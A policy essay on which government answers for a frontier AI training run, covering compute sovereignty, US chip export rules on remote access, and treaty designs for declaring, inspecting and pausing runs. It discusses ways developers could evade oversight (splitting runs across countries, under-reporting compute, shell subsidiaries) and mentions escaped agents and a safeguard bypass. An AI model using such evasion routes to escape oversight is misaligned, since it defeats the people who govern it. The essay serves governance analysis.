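If a training run must be reported, some government has to report it. For a smelter or a disease outbreak, that is normally the government of the country it is in. But a Chinese company might train a model in Malaysia, in a data centre owned by a Singaporean firm, on chips from the American company Nvidia. Each of the four governments can claim some authority over the run, and perhaps none of them knows everything the others would want to know.

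### Territorial sovereignty

In 1906, an American general visited Palmas, a small island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, and found the Dutch flag flying. Spain had ceded the Philippines to the United States in 1898, and the Americans thought the island was included. The two countries took the dispute to arbitration before Max Huber, the Swiss judge whose casting vote had decided the *Lotus* case. In 1928 he awarded Palmas to the Netherlands because the Dutch had exercised authority there continuously and peacefully, which outweighed any claim Spain might have had from discovering the island.

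Huber defined sovereignty over a part of the globe as the right to exercise there, "to the exclusion of any other State, the functions of a State". He added that this right carries a duty to protect the rights of other states within the territory. The International Court of Justice later applied this idea to the mines off Albania.

The right is exclusive mainly in enforcement. As in *Lotus*, a government may make rules for events abroad that affect its own territory. It may also make rules for its nationals abroad, but it may enforce any of these rules only at home unless the other state consents. The United States, for example, taxes its citizens in Brazil. Its tax inspectors can't search a flat in São Paulo, but they can seize the taxpayer's house in Ohio. For the same reason, an American company with staff and money at home will usually obey an American order about its data centre in Norway.

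Several governments can claim authority over one data centre. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, point out that a legal claim doesn't by itself give a government control. Whether a government can access the data or restrict the use of the chips depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and any agreements with other states.

### The three levels of compute sovereignty

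Compute sovereignty is a state's practical ability to decide who may use AI computing power, and for what. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides it into three levels: how much AI compute is located on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

The researchers examined nine cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power over the internet, which together have about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* lists them as Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and three much smaller European firms. The researchers counted 225 "regions", or clusters of large connected data centres, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suitable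 for training. The United States had 26 regions with AI chips, China had 22 and the EU had 27. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

By this count the EU is slightly ahead of the United States. The count is a poor guide to frontier training because a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with 100,000. OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes the method, calls the missing quantities the method's main limitation. The census also leaves out private clusters, such as those on which Meta trained its early Llama models, and government machines, so the defence ministry's sealed facility wouldn't appear in it.

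The same researchers, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, had tried the method on six providers in October 2023 for *Compute North vs. Compute South*. They found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and 30 of those countries had AI chips. Seventeen, counting Hong Kong separately, had the newer chips suited to training, and the researchers called them the "Compute North". The other 13, the "Compute South", had older chips that were more useful for running finished models. They called countries without any public cloud AI compute the "Compute Desert". Only the United States and the Netherlands had regions offering the H100, the best chip at the time.

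Maps of this kind go out of date quickly. In 2023, none of the three cloud regions in the United Arab Emirates had AI chips, and Malaysia's only region offered a chip model from 2017. Three years later, the US government thought both countries important enough to restrict chip exports to them.

Many host countries have no domestically owned AI data centres. ITPro quotes the later study as finding that only the United States, China and "a handful of European countries" have domestically operated AI data centres on their own soil. Counting small local providers outside the census might add a few more countries.

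To study ownership, Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data-centre projects, worth a total of $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States. Some of the projects were only planned. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by value, and 56% by value of the projects described as being for AI. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, though this is probably too low because China publishes little about its projects. Domestic companies operated 11%. The researchers could not identify an operator for more than a third of the total value, so the American share may be higher.

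They also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the rest, then:

American share = 54% + (0.48 × 46%) ≈ 76%

The US government would thus have a legal claim, by territory or nationality, on about three-quarters of the world's computing capacity. This estimate is rough because it combines two sources and uses investment as a substitute for computing power, but the true figure would have to be much lower to change the conclusion.

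Chip supply is even more concentrated. Most of the chips in the census came from Nvidia, which has them made in Taiwan, and manufacturers of the most advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore also withhold supplies, although the United States has used this power far more. China is trying to replace Nvidia's chips with its own.

Hardly any government can be sovereign at all three levels. Brookings (2026) instead recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies what it depends on at each layer and spreads that dependence over several suppliers and allies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that countries behind the frontier may care more about adopting AI quickly than about owning it. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer "sovereign" products to meet the demand for sovereignty.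 Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products give governments more control over infrastructure and data but often shift their dependence rather than reduce it.

The three levels leave out the company that trains the model, because developers often rent their chips. The developer's home state may matter more than any of the three levels for oversight of a training run.

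### How compute differs from territory

A data centre in Malaysia can be under several governments at once, whereas the island of Palmas could be Dutch or American but not both. Malaysia decides whether the data centre gets electricity, and the United States decides whether it can buy more Nvidia chips. If the owner is Singaporean, Singapore can give the owner orders.

Compute is also easy to rent and to move. States have sometimes leased land, as China leased the New Territories to Britain in 1898, but that lease required a treaty and ran for 99 years. A developer can rent 10,000 chips for a month without any government reviewing the contract. It can also move a model abroad quickly. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 800 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send to another continent in about 11 minutes. If a government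 bans a training run on its territory, the developer may therefore continue it in another country.

All states have equal legal sovereignty over their territory. Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has the same right over its island as China has over its provinces. But roughly 160 of the UN's 193 members don't appear in the cloud census. A treaty that relied only on host states would give most governments no role, and one that relied on chip suppliers would leave most of the work to the United States.

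The two kinds of sovereignty also end in different ways. States historically lost territory by conquest, but since 1945 conquest has not transferred sovereignty in law. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council declared the annexation void, and Kuwait remained a sovereign state while Iraqi troops held its capital. Compute sovereignty has no legal existence apart from practical control, so another state can end it by refusing an export licence.

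The loss is gradual, because installed chips keep working. But if the compute used in frontier runs continues to grow 4.5-fold a year, a country with just enough chips for a frontier run today would have about a twentieth of what it needed two years later.

### American control over chips abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. The restrictions also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Nvidia needs permission to send a chip from Taiwan to certain countries even if the chip never enters the United States.

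The policy has changed direction. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. A year later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau.

The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent anywhere in the world. But such a company could get round the restrictions by renting the use of the same chips in somebody else's data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. BIS (2026) described the problem as "remote computing arrangements" in third countries.

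According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates roughly as follows:

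TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers gives a TPP of about 16,000. The result is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the speed doubles and the bit length halves. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the same figure.

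At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than six weeks and one the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. Any Chinese company that rents enough American chips abroad for a frontier run will therefore be far above the threshold. Splitting the order between sites that are networked to work as one doesn't avoid the threshold, since it applies to "linked data centers" together. It is less clear whether sites are counted together if they belong to different owners and only the customer connects them.

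Unlike the American laws on frontier models, this rule in effect requires permission before a run starts, though only for companies from China and 21 other countries, plus Macau, and only when they use American chips outside their own borders. It covers every use of the chips except recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that it covers customers who train models on behalf of such companies, so a Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by hiring a Malaysian one to do the training.

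The rule also applies to chips that have already been sold. If a foreign data centre starts providing that much compute to a Chinese company, its owner must ask BIS for authorisation, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already had such customers before the rule had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

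### Is a supplier's veto sovereignty?

The case for calling this sovereignty is stronger than it used to be. Under the November rule, the US government decides whether a Malaysian owner may rent chips located in Malaysia to a Chinese customer, even though the owner has already paid for the chips and no party to the contract is American. If compute sovereignty is the practical ability to decide who may use computing power, the United States seems to hold some of that sovereignty over chips in Malaysia.

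An obvious objection is that this is only leverage. When Arab oil producers stopped supplying the Netherlands in 1973, the Dutch government banned driving on Sundays, but nobody concluded that Saudi Arabia had sovereignty over Dutch roads. Lehdonvirta himself compares computing power to oil. He told the *New York Times*, in a remark that ITPro repeats, that producers of computing power could gain a similar outsized influence on international affairs, which is a weaker claim than sovereignty.

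The reply is mostly right. The United States can prevent a Malaysian data centre from getting new chips, but it can't order the centre to train a particular model or send officials to switch it off. If Malaysia told the owner to ignore the November rule, the existing chips would continue to run, and the US Commerce Department would have to respond from outside the country. According to The Vanguard USA, the department has said that it might use import restrictions or put offenders on a trade blacklist. A supplier's leverage also shrinks as soon as someone else can sell a good enough chip, and each refusal gives customers a reason to look for one.

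Still, the November rule goes beyond refusing to sell and asserts authority to make law for conduct abroad, relying on leverage instead of enforcement. The comparison with oil would also fail if manufacturers built chips that could be disabled remotely. The supplier's government could then enforce its rules inside another country without sending anyone there, which is very close to what Huber said only the territorial state may do.

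The distinction matters for the duty to prevent harm abroad, which covers activities under a state's "jurisdiction or control". A country injured by a training run in Malaysia could argue that the United States shared this duty because it claimed the right to decide who used the chips. The United States would presumably answer that licensing a product doesn't mean controlling what people do with it. That answer is reasonable for an ordinary export, but less convincing when the licence depends on who the data centre's customers are and continues to apply after the sale.

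### Control over the model and the market

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could restrict access to an AI model without restricting the chips that run it. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. According to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time.

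Anthropic understood that the restrictions were a response to a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and said that other public models had the capabilities the method revealed. On 26 June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

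The legal basis was doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS had said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The November rule also removed the formal export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. So the US government has no standing list of models it controls in this way, but companies now know that they may receive a letter.

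None of the three levels of compute sovereignty would have protected a foreign user. A German hospital that used Fable 5 through a German-owned data centre in Frankfurt would still have lost access, because the developer was American. The ban on foreign employees could matter even more for training, because a similar order in the middle of a run might remove many of the people working on it.

The European Union's influence comes instead from its market of about 450 million people, which allows the AI Act to reach models trained abroad. According to the Act's recitals, a developer that sells a model there must respect European copyright rules wherever the training took place, so the law already applies to some choices made during a foreign run. The Commission can impose fines and order a model's withdrawal from the market, but it can't stop the run and has no power over a developer with no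 European business.

European officials nevertheless worry about who owns the data centres. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four tiers of sovereignty requirements, with the strictest for sensitive government work. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, explains that the aim is to shield such work from two laws that apply to providers wherever they operate. The American CLOUD Act requires American companies to hand over data they hold in any country, and China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese companies to assist state intelligence at home and abroad.

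### Malaysia and the digital embassies

Malaysia has taken the opposite course and hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres. Huynh analyses this using the political scientist Stephen Krasner's categories of sovereignty. Malaysia gives up some "Westphalian" sovereignty, its independence from outside authority, because American and Chinese providers remain subject to their home countries' laws when they operate there. In return it gains "interdependence" sovereignty, which *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines as the ability to regulate what crosses a country's borders. Malaysia can turn to one power if the other threatens to cut it off.

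This hedge has become less valuable since November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, but companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report. Amazon can therefore expand there much more easily than Alibaba or a Malaysian firm. Malaysia still has ordinary territorial powers, and its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Any host state could easily copy this measure, and officials could use the disclosures to work out how large a run a site could support.

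A state can also agree to give up some of its authority over a data centre. In 2017, Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty for a "data embassy", a set of Estonian government servers in a Luxembourg data centre. The land remains Luxembourg's, but its officials may not enter the Estonian part without permission, much as police may not enter a foreign embassy. In 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would extend a similar idea to AI by allowing foreign governments and companies to keep data centres in the kingdom under foreign law.

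Estonia wanted a safe backup of its public records in case of an attack, which is uncontroversial. The host of such a site would count it as its own compute at the first level but would have agreed in advance not to look inside. If a foreign ministry trained a frontier model there, the host could hardly assess the danger to its neighbours. A sensible host would exempt training runs from the no-inspection rule when it drafted the treaty.

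### Which state answers for a run

The four training runs below are invented. American chips power all of them, so the United States is always the main supplier state.

| | Developer's home state | Host state | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gulf run | United States | UAE | 3 × 10^26 |
| The rented run | China | Malaysia | 10^26 |
| The spread-out run | Germany | Norway, Spain and Canada | 1.8 × 10^26 |
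| The two-stage run | South Korea | South Korea, then India | 1.1 × 10^26 |

**An American company trains in the Gulf.** Suppose an Emirati firm owns the data centre. The UAE looks sovereign at the first two levels, but it decides almost nothing about the model. It can still stop the run by cutting the power or sending in the police. The US government can also stop it, by ordering the American developer to halt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chips for the UAE now need an American licence unless only pre-approved companies are involved, so the US government can also prevent the site from growing. Neither government can easily keep the run going if the other objects.

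Both the UAE and the United States could notify other countries. The UAE knows about the building and its electricity, while the American authorities can more easily find out about the model. Under the International Law Commission's approach, the host state has the main duty. There is good reason to keep it responsible, because an escaped agent would start from Emirati networks and the UAE chose to host the run. To learn about the model, the UAE could insist on seeing the same safety evaluations as the US government before it supplied the power.

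But the run should count as American. The developer in the United States decides what to train, keeps the weights and can take the project elsewhere. If a treaty counted runs by location, the US could move its largest ones to the Gulf and truthfully report that few took place at home.

Suppose a Chinese company rents 20,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre with a Singaporean owner. At 40% utilisation, the chips would take just under five months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Malaysia could stop the run at the site, China could order its company to stop, and Singapore could order the owner to end the contract. The United States could refuse the licence that the November rule requires. In practice, the American decision would probably come first, because few data-centre owners would risk their future supply of chips for one customer.

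The United States may therefore have the strongest veto, but the run is still Chinese. If the chips made it American, nearly every frontier run would be American too. China is also best placed to notify others, since it can demand details from its own company. Malaysia would know the number of chips from its new disclosure rule, but not what they were computing.

China would have little reason to notify anyone, though, because an honest report of the run would give the US the evidence it needed to cut the company off. The company would do better to hide behind local customers, which would make the run hard to oversee. A treaty could forbid states to use safety reports for export control, but the US would have to ignore something it knew, and China would have to believe that it was doing so. Of the four cases, this is the one where existing compute controls most discourage the openness that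 safety would require.

Suppose a German company splits a training run across three countries, with 9 × 10^25 operations in Norway, 6 × 10^25 in Spain and 3 × 10^25 in Canada. The whole run exceeds 10^26 operations, but no single country's share does. The German government can order the company to stop everywhere, while a host can only withdraw its own share. If the run was due to take three months and Norway pulled out halfway, Spain and Canada would have to do the remaining half at half the original speed. That would take them three months instead of six weeks, so the run would finish six weeks late.

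Each host has the full duty to prevent an escape from its territory, whatever its share of the computation. In the usual methods for training over slow connections, each site keeps a complete copy of the model, works on it for a while and then combines its changes with those of the others. Canada does a sixth of the computation, but a thief or an escaping agent needs only the copy in Canada. Germany should report the whole run once, as German, and name the hosts so that they know what they are hosting. The American rule's definition of "linked data centers" shows that officials can define this kind of arrangement, although they wrote it to restrict customers, not to share information between hosts.

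The supplier state has less influence here because the chips are already in place and the November rule doesn't apply to the developer's country. The US could threaten to refuse future sales, but it would be threatening four friendly governments.

A South Korean company might pre-train a model at home and post-train it in India, using 8 × 10^25 operations for the first stage and 3 × 10^25 for the second. Until the weights leave the country, South Korea can stop the run on its own. Afterwards, India can stop the work at the Indian site, while South Korea can still give orders to the company. The company may have a copy of the weights in each country, so stopping the training in one doesn't determine what happens to the model in the other.

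The stages should count as one South Korean run. Otherwise, the company could stay under a threshold of 10^26 operations by sending its engineers abroad for part of the training. But India may well be hosting the more dangerous part. If the company uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to hack, the model gains that ability in India. India therefore needs to know about the model it is receiving as well as how many operations it is adding, and South Korea should describe the model to India before the transfer. South Korea should then notify other countries of the run as a whole, and India should notify them of any unexpected result on its territory.

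The answer changes if an unrelated Indian company does the second stage with weights that the South Korean company has published. South Korea can no longer stop the second stage, and it would be unfair to count an Indian company's decision as a South Korean run. The new work should therefore count as India's, with a note of which model it started from. Similarly, under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The second stage uses 37.5%, so the Indian company would qualify. But a third is a very high threshold for fine-tuning, and a company that added a dangerous ability with much less compute would fall below it. For a rule about international danger, the purpose of the modification would be a better test.

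Assigning runs to the developer's home state works only if the developer has a real connection to that state. Many shipowners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia despite having few other ties there, partly to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. An AI company could likewise incorporate a subsidiary in a state with no AI law and let it sign the contracts. Negotiators could borrow the American test of where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, and add a test of where the people directing the training are based. A joint venture between companies from two countries would still need its own rule, perhaps requiring both governments to report it and to name each other in their reports.

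A government's own training run is easy to attribute because it belongs to the state whose ministry ordered it, wherever the chips are. A defence ministry that trains a model in secret on its own territory is the developer, the host and the authority that would have to notify everyone else.

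## How far international oversight may reach and who decides

Naming the state that answers for a training run doesn't settle what other states may ask of it. They might want only a message after an accident, or they might want the power to forbid the run. From least to most demanding, the possible degrees of oversight are:

1. Incident notice: the state tells others that something has gone wrong.
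2. Advance declaration: it tells them about a run before the run begins.
3. Outside evaluation: it lets testers from abroad examine the model.
4. Inspection: it admits foreign or international officials to its data centres.
5. Prior authorisation: the run can't start until an outside body approves it.
6. Prohibition: nobody may carry out the run.

The order is approximate, since a government might rather let inspectors count its chips than give its most capable model to a rival's testers. Some proposals also combine several degrees of oversight. The Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recommends compulsory incident reports, testing for models that reach agreed capability thresholds, and international verification only for the most capable systems.

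### Why one threshold is not enough

A stricter duty prevents more harm, but it also costs more each time a government applies it to a harmless run. Moving up to the next degree is worthwhile when:

probability that the run is dangerous > extra cost ÷ (extra share of harm prevented × size of the harm)

Suppose a dangerous run would do $1 trillion of damage, and each degree includes the lighter ones. All the figures in this table are invented:

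| Degree | Cost per run | Share of harm prevented | Worth adding above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance declaration | $100,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Outside evaluation | $10 million | 20% | 1 in 19,000 |
| Inspection | $100 million | 30% | 1 in 1,100 |
| Prior authorisation | $1 billion | 60% | 1 in 330 |
| Prohibition | $10 billion | 90% | 1 in 33 |

A government that expected ten times the damage would divide every probability threshold by ten, but prohibition would still make sense only for runs about 3,000 times as likely to be dangerous as those worth declaring. A treaty with a single threshold for every measure will either ban many harmless runs or leave other states uninformed about runs they have good reason to ask about.

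The European Union uses a single threshold to trigger several duties. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. These duties are fairly light, and the EU bans nothing at that threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also proposes a single compute threshold, but a run above it would have to pause only if evaluators found an unacceptable risk, which amounts to a further threshold based on judgement.

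The duty to notify other countries of an incident shouldn't depend on the size of the training run. They need to know about an escaped agent just as much when the run was small.

Negotiators can't choose the other thresholds separately, however. To enforce a ban above 10^24 FLOP, inspectors must also check runs well below it, because a developer who means to break the ban will under-report its compute. Each degree of oversight still needs its own threshold, but a lower ban requires a lower inspection threshold, so a state that agrees to a low ban has in effect also agreed to a good deal of inspection.

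### What a government can report

The United States and China have already accepted a form of incident notification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies their notification channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other but includes no means of verification or enforcement.

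A government can share information about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, points out that no US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines. President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, but *Delo* notes that the task force is not a regulator, and it isn't clear what would happen to a company that refused. California's emergency office could well learn of an accident before any federal agency does.

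The Chinese government has ample power over its companies, but according to Delo it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which are short of technical staff. Many of the best experts work in private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models. So for both countries, even the lightest international duty depends on domestic rules that are missing or incomplete.

Advance declaration is a heavier obligation for a state, but nuclear rivals have accepted it for weapons tests. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every strategic ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice did not include anything about the missile's design. A declaration of a training run could be equally short, giving the site, the start date and the planned number of operations.

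### Britain's access to American models

Outside evaluation has proved difficult even between close allies. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release by arrangement with the companies that make them. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, says that in September 2026 Trump administration officials told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until the American authorities had judged them secure. As a result, Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

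The block lasted only weeks. On 11 October, Reuters relayed a Telegraph report that the administration had changed its mind. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* describes the original measure as a request to developers, while Bloomberg describes a policy that required White House approval. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

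The American government had an understandable reason to test the models first, since giving any foreign agency a model that can break into well-defended computers is sensitive. But Britain had no right to the models that it could invoke when its access stopped. Other countries can place little reliance on a developer's willingness to be tested if its home state can overrule it informally. A treaty that relied on outside evaluation would have to forbid such informal intervention, perhaps by giving the home state a fixed number of days to test first.

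Technology may eventually make the sharing less sensitive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes secure areas within chips that run only code both sides have approved, which would let a tester evaluate a model without holding its weights or showing the developer the test. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state trying to break in.

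### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban required inspections, but every visit was also a chance to spy. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. The talks didn't produce a complete ban, and the treaty that the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

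The number of inspections means little by itself, because the chance of reaching the site of a hidden training run also depends on how many sites are suspect. Suppose a country is hiding a run in one of 50 data centres large enough for it. Three random inspections have a 6% chance of reaching the right site, and seven have a 14% chance. If records of chip use narrow the search to ten sites, the chances rise to 30% and 70%, so three inspections with good records are better than seven without them.

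The War on the Rocks analysis applies this history to an imagined agreement between the United States and China that would give warning without capping anyone's progress. Each country would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute on certain chips, and any undeclared or unmonitored run above that amount would be forbidden. National laws would require laboratories and data-centre operators to keep records that reveal any tampering. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would check selected records against lists of chips. If something didn't match, the secretariat could ask for access to the site under agreed conditions.

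Even so, the inspected state would reveal a lot. The same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. To check whether a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor may ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. A rival could use the answers to work out how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. A series of harmless-looking reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. AI makes this worse because the rival can store the records and analyse them later with better systems. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this conflict between transparency and security explains why arms control is so rare.

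As a remedy, War on the Rocks proposes separating evidence of compliance from all other information and letting the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. American and Russian inspectors did something similar under the 2010 New START treaty, counting the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. Nobody has yet shown that a data centre can be inspected while its other information stays hidden from a capable state.

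At large sites, a lower threshold for banned training runs also makes inspection much more intrusive. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre could account for enough of its chip-hours that too few remain unexplained for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in three months. Inspectors would need a reliable explanation for 68% of the site's chip-hours to rule out a secret run of 10^26 operations, and for 99.7% to rule out one of 10^24. The higher figure leaves almost no room for military or commercial work that the owner wants to keep private.

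Scher and Thiergart report that most of the less intrusive technical methods need years of research, while inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. A state that signed an agreement soon would therefore have to accept more intrusion than one that signed later, unless governments funded the research first.

### Certifying governments

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify governments rather than companies. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise the plan, the organisation would set standards and check whether each state enforced them. States would require developers to get a licence to train above a compute threshold, and data-centre owners could refuse to serve anyone without one. To be certified, a government would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

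Civil aviation works in much the same way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments supervise their airlines, and American regulators can stop a country's airlines from adding flights to the United States if their government supervises them poorly. Auditing a regulator is much less intrusive than searching a data centre. It also leaves the decision about each training run to the state concerned, so it would reveal little about a government that supervised its companies well but did not supervise its own defence ministry.

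The plan depends on trade. If the United States and China were certified, few other countries could accept the loss of trade from staying out. If the United States refused, certified countries would have to restrict imports of the AI products they use most. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a related argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to open their combined market only to developers that accept testing and independent audits. Such a group would produce more than a quarter of the world's output, which would give it influence over any company that wants to sell there, but not over a model that a government trained for itself.

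### A network of national institutes

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommend, would work through national AI safety institutes like Britain's. The institutes would set the compute threshold and decide how to count the operations. They or other public bodies would test every model above the threshold during training, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause the run.

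This plan provides for outside evaluation and a power to stop a run, but requires no approval before training starts. It is also the easiest to build from existing parts. Its main weakness is the choice of evaluator. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own country, so institutes would have to accept each other's results. An American or Chinese institute, under its own government's authority, would then decide on the runs that worry other countries most.

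Funding is also a problem. Delo puts the main American testing centre's annual budget at $15 million and the British institute's at nearly $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. If the American centre tested all 59, it would have about $250,000 for each. An international network might do better to pool its funding, so that the institute with the most models to test doesn't have the least money.

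### An international agency with power over runs

MIRI's plans go furthest. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, to enforce limits on training and on dangerous research. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will doesn't exist.

A related draft treaty, on the companion website to the MIRI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same compute thresholds and combines several degrees of oversight. Before any run between the monitoring threshold and the ban, a state would give the treaty's agency the training code, an estimate of the number of operations and supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked, subject to appeal. The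 agency could also ask for checkpoints during training and, if it saw worrying abilities, pause that run or a class of similar runs.

To protect secrets, the draft makes the agency the only outsider that learns about a run. The agency would tell other governments nothing about declared runs unless it found a violation. This protects developers better than notifying every neighbour would, but a country exposed to a dangerous run would have to trust the agency completely.

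Any such plan assumes that the United States and China want restraint. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both. In a companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that limits on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited.

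An invented example shows how closely the two claims depend on each other. Suppose each government values winning the race at 10, losing it at −10 and mutual restraint at 0. Racing also risks a disaster, with an expected harm of 8 to each government that races. Two equally matched rivals that race can each expect −8. A leader with an 80% chance of winning can expect 8 − 2 − 8 = −2, so it too prefers mutual restraint. But a government that races in secret while the other holds back can expect 10 − 8 = 2. Both governments therefore want the agreement, and both would gain by cheating unless they were likely to be caught. If the leader puts the expected harm at only 5, it can expect 1 from an open race and has no reason to sign. The War on the Rocks analysis similarly concludes that a government that expects a lasting advantage from its lead has no incentive to accept even monitoring.

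A proposal of October 2026 would have manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of the more than two dozen researchers behind the proposal. The researchers envisage a halt of perhaps ten years. This would reduce the need for trust, because inspectors would not have to know as much about what each new chip was computing. They would still have to deal with the millions of training chips already installed and with any factory that kept producing them. The new chips could also be set to run only approved models, according to one of the researchers, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, but whoever kept the list of models would then have far more power than any inspector.

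### Who moves the line

Any compute threshold needs revision as algorithms improve. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review has the member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions may be necessary every couple of months, which is too often for ministers to meet. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets the agency's technical secretariat change the thresholds by a set procedure.

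Experts can work out how much more a developer can achieve with 10^24 operations than a year ago, but not how much risk a country should accept. A treaty could separate the two tasks. Governments would vote on the ability or risk they wanted to limit, and a technical body would convert that limit into an operation count, within bounds that governments had also approved.

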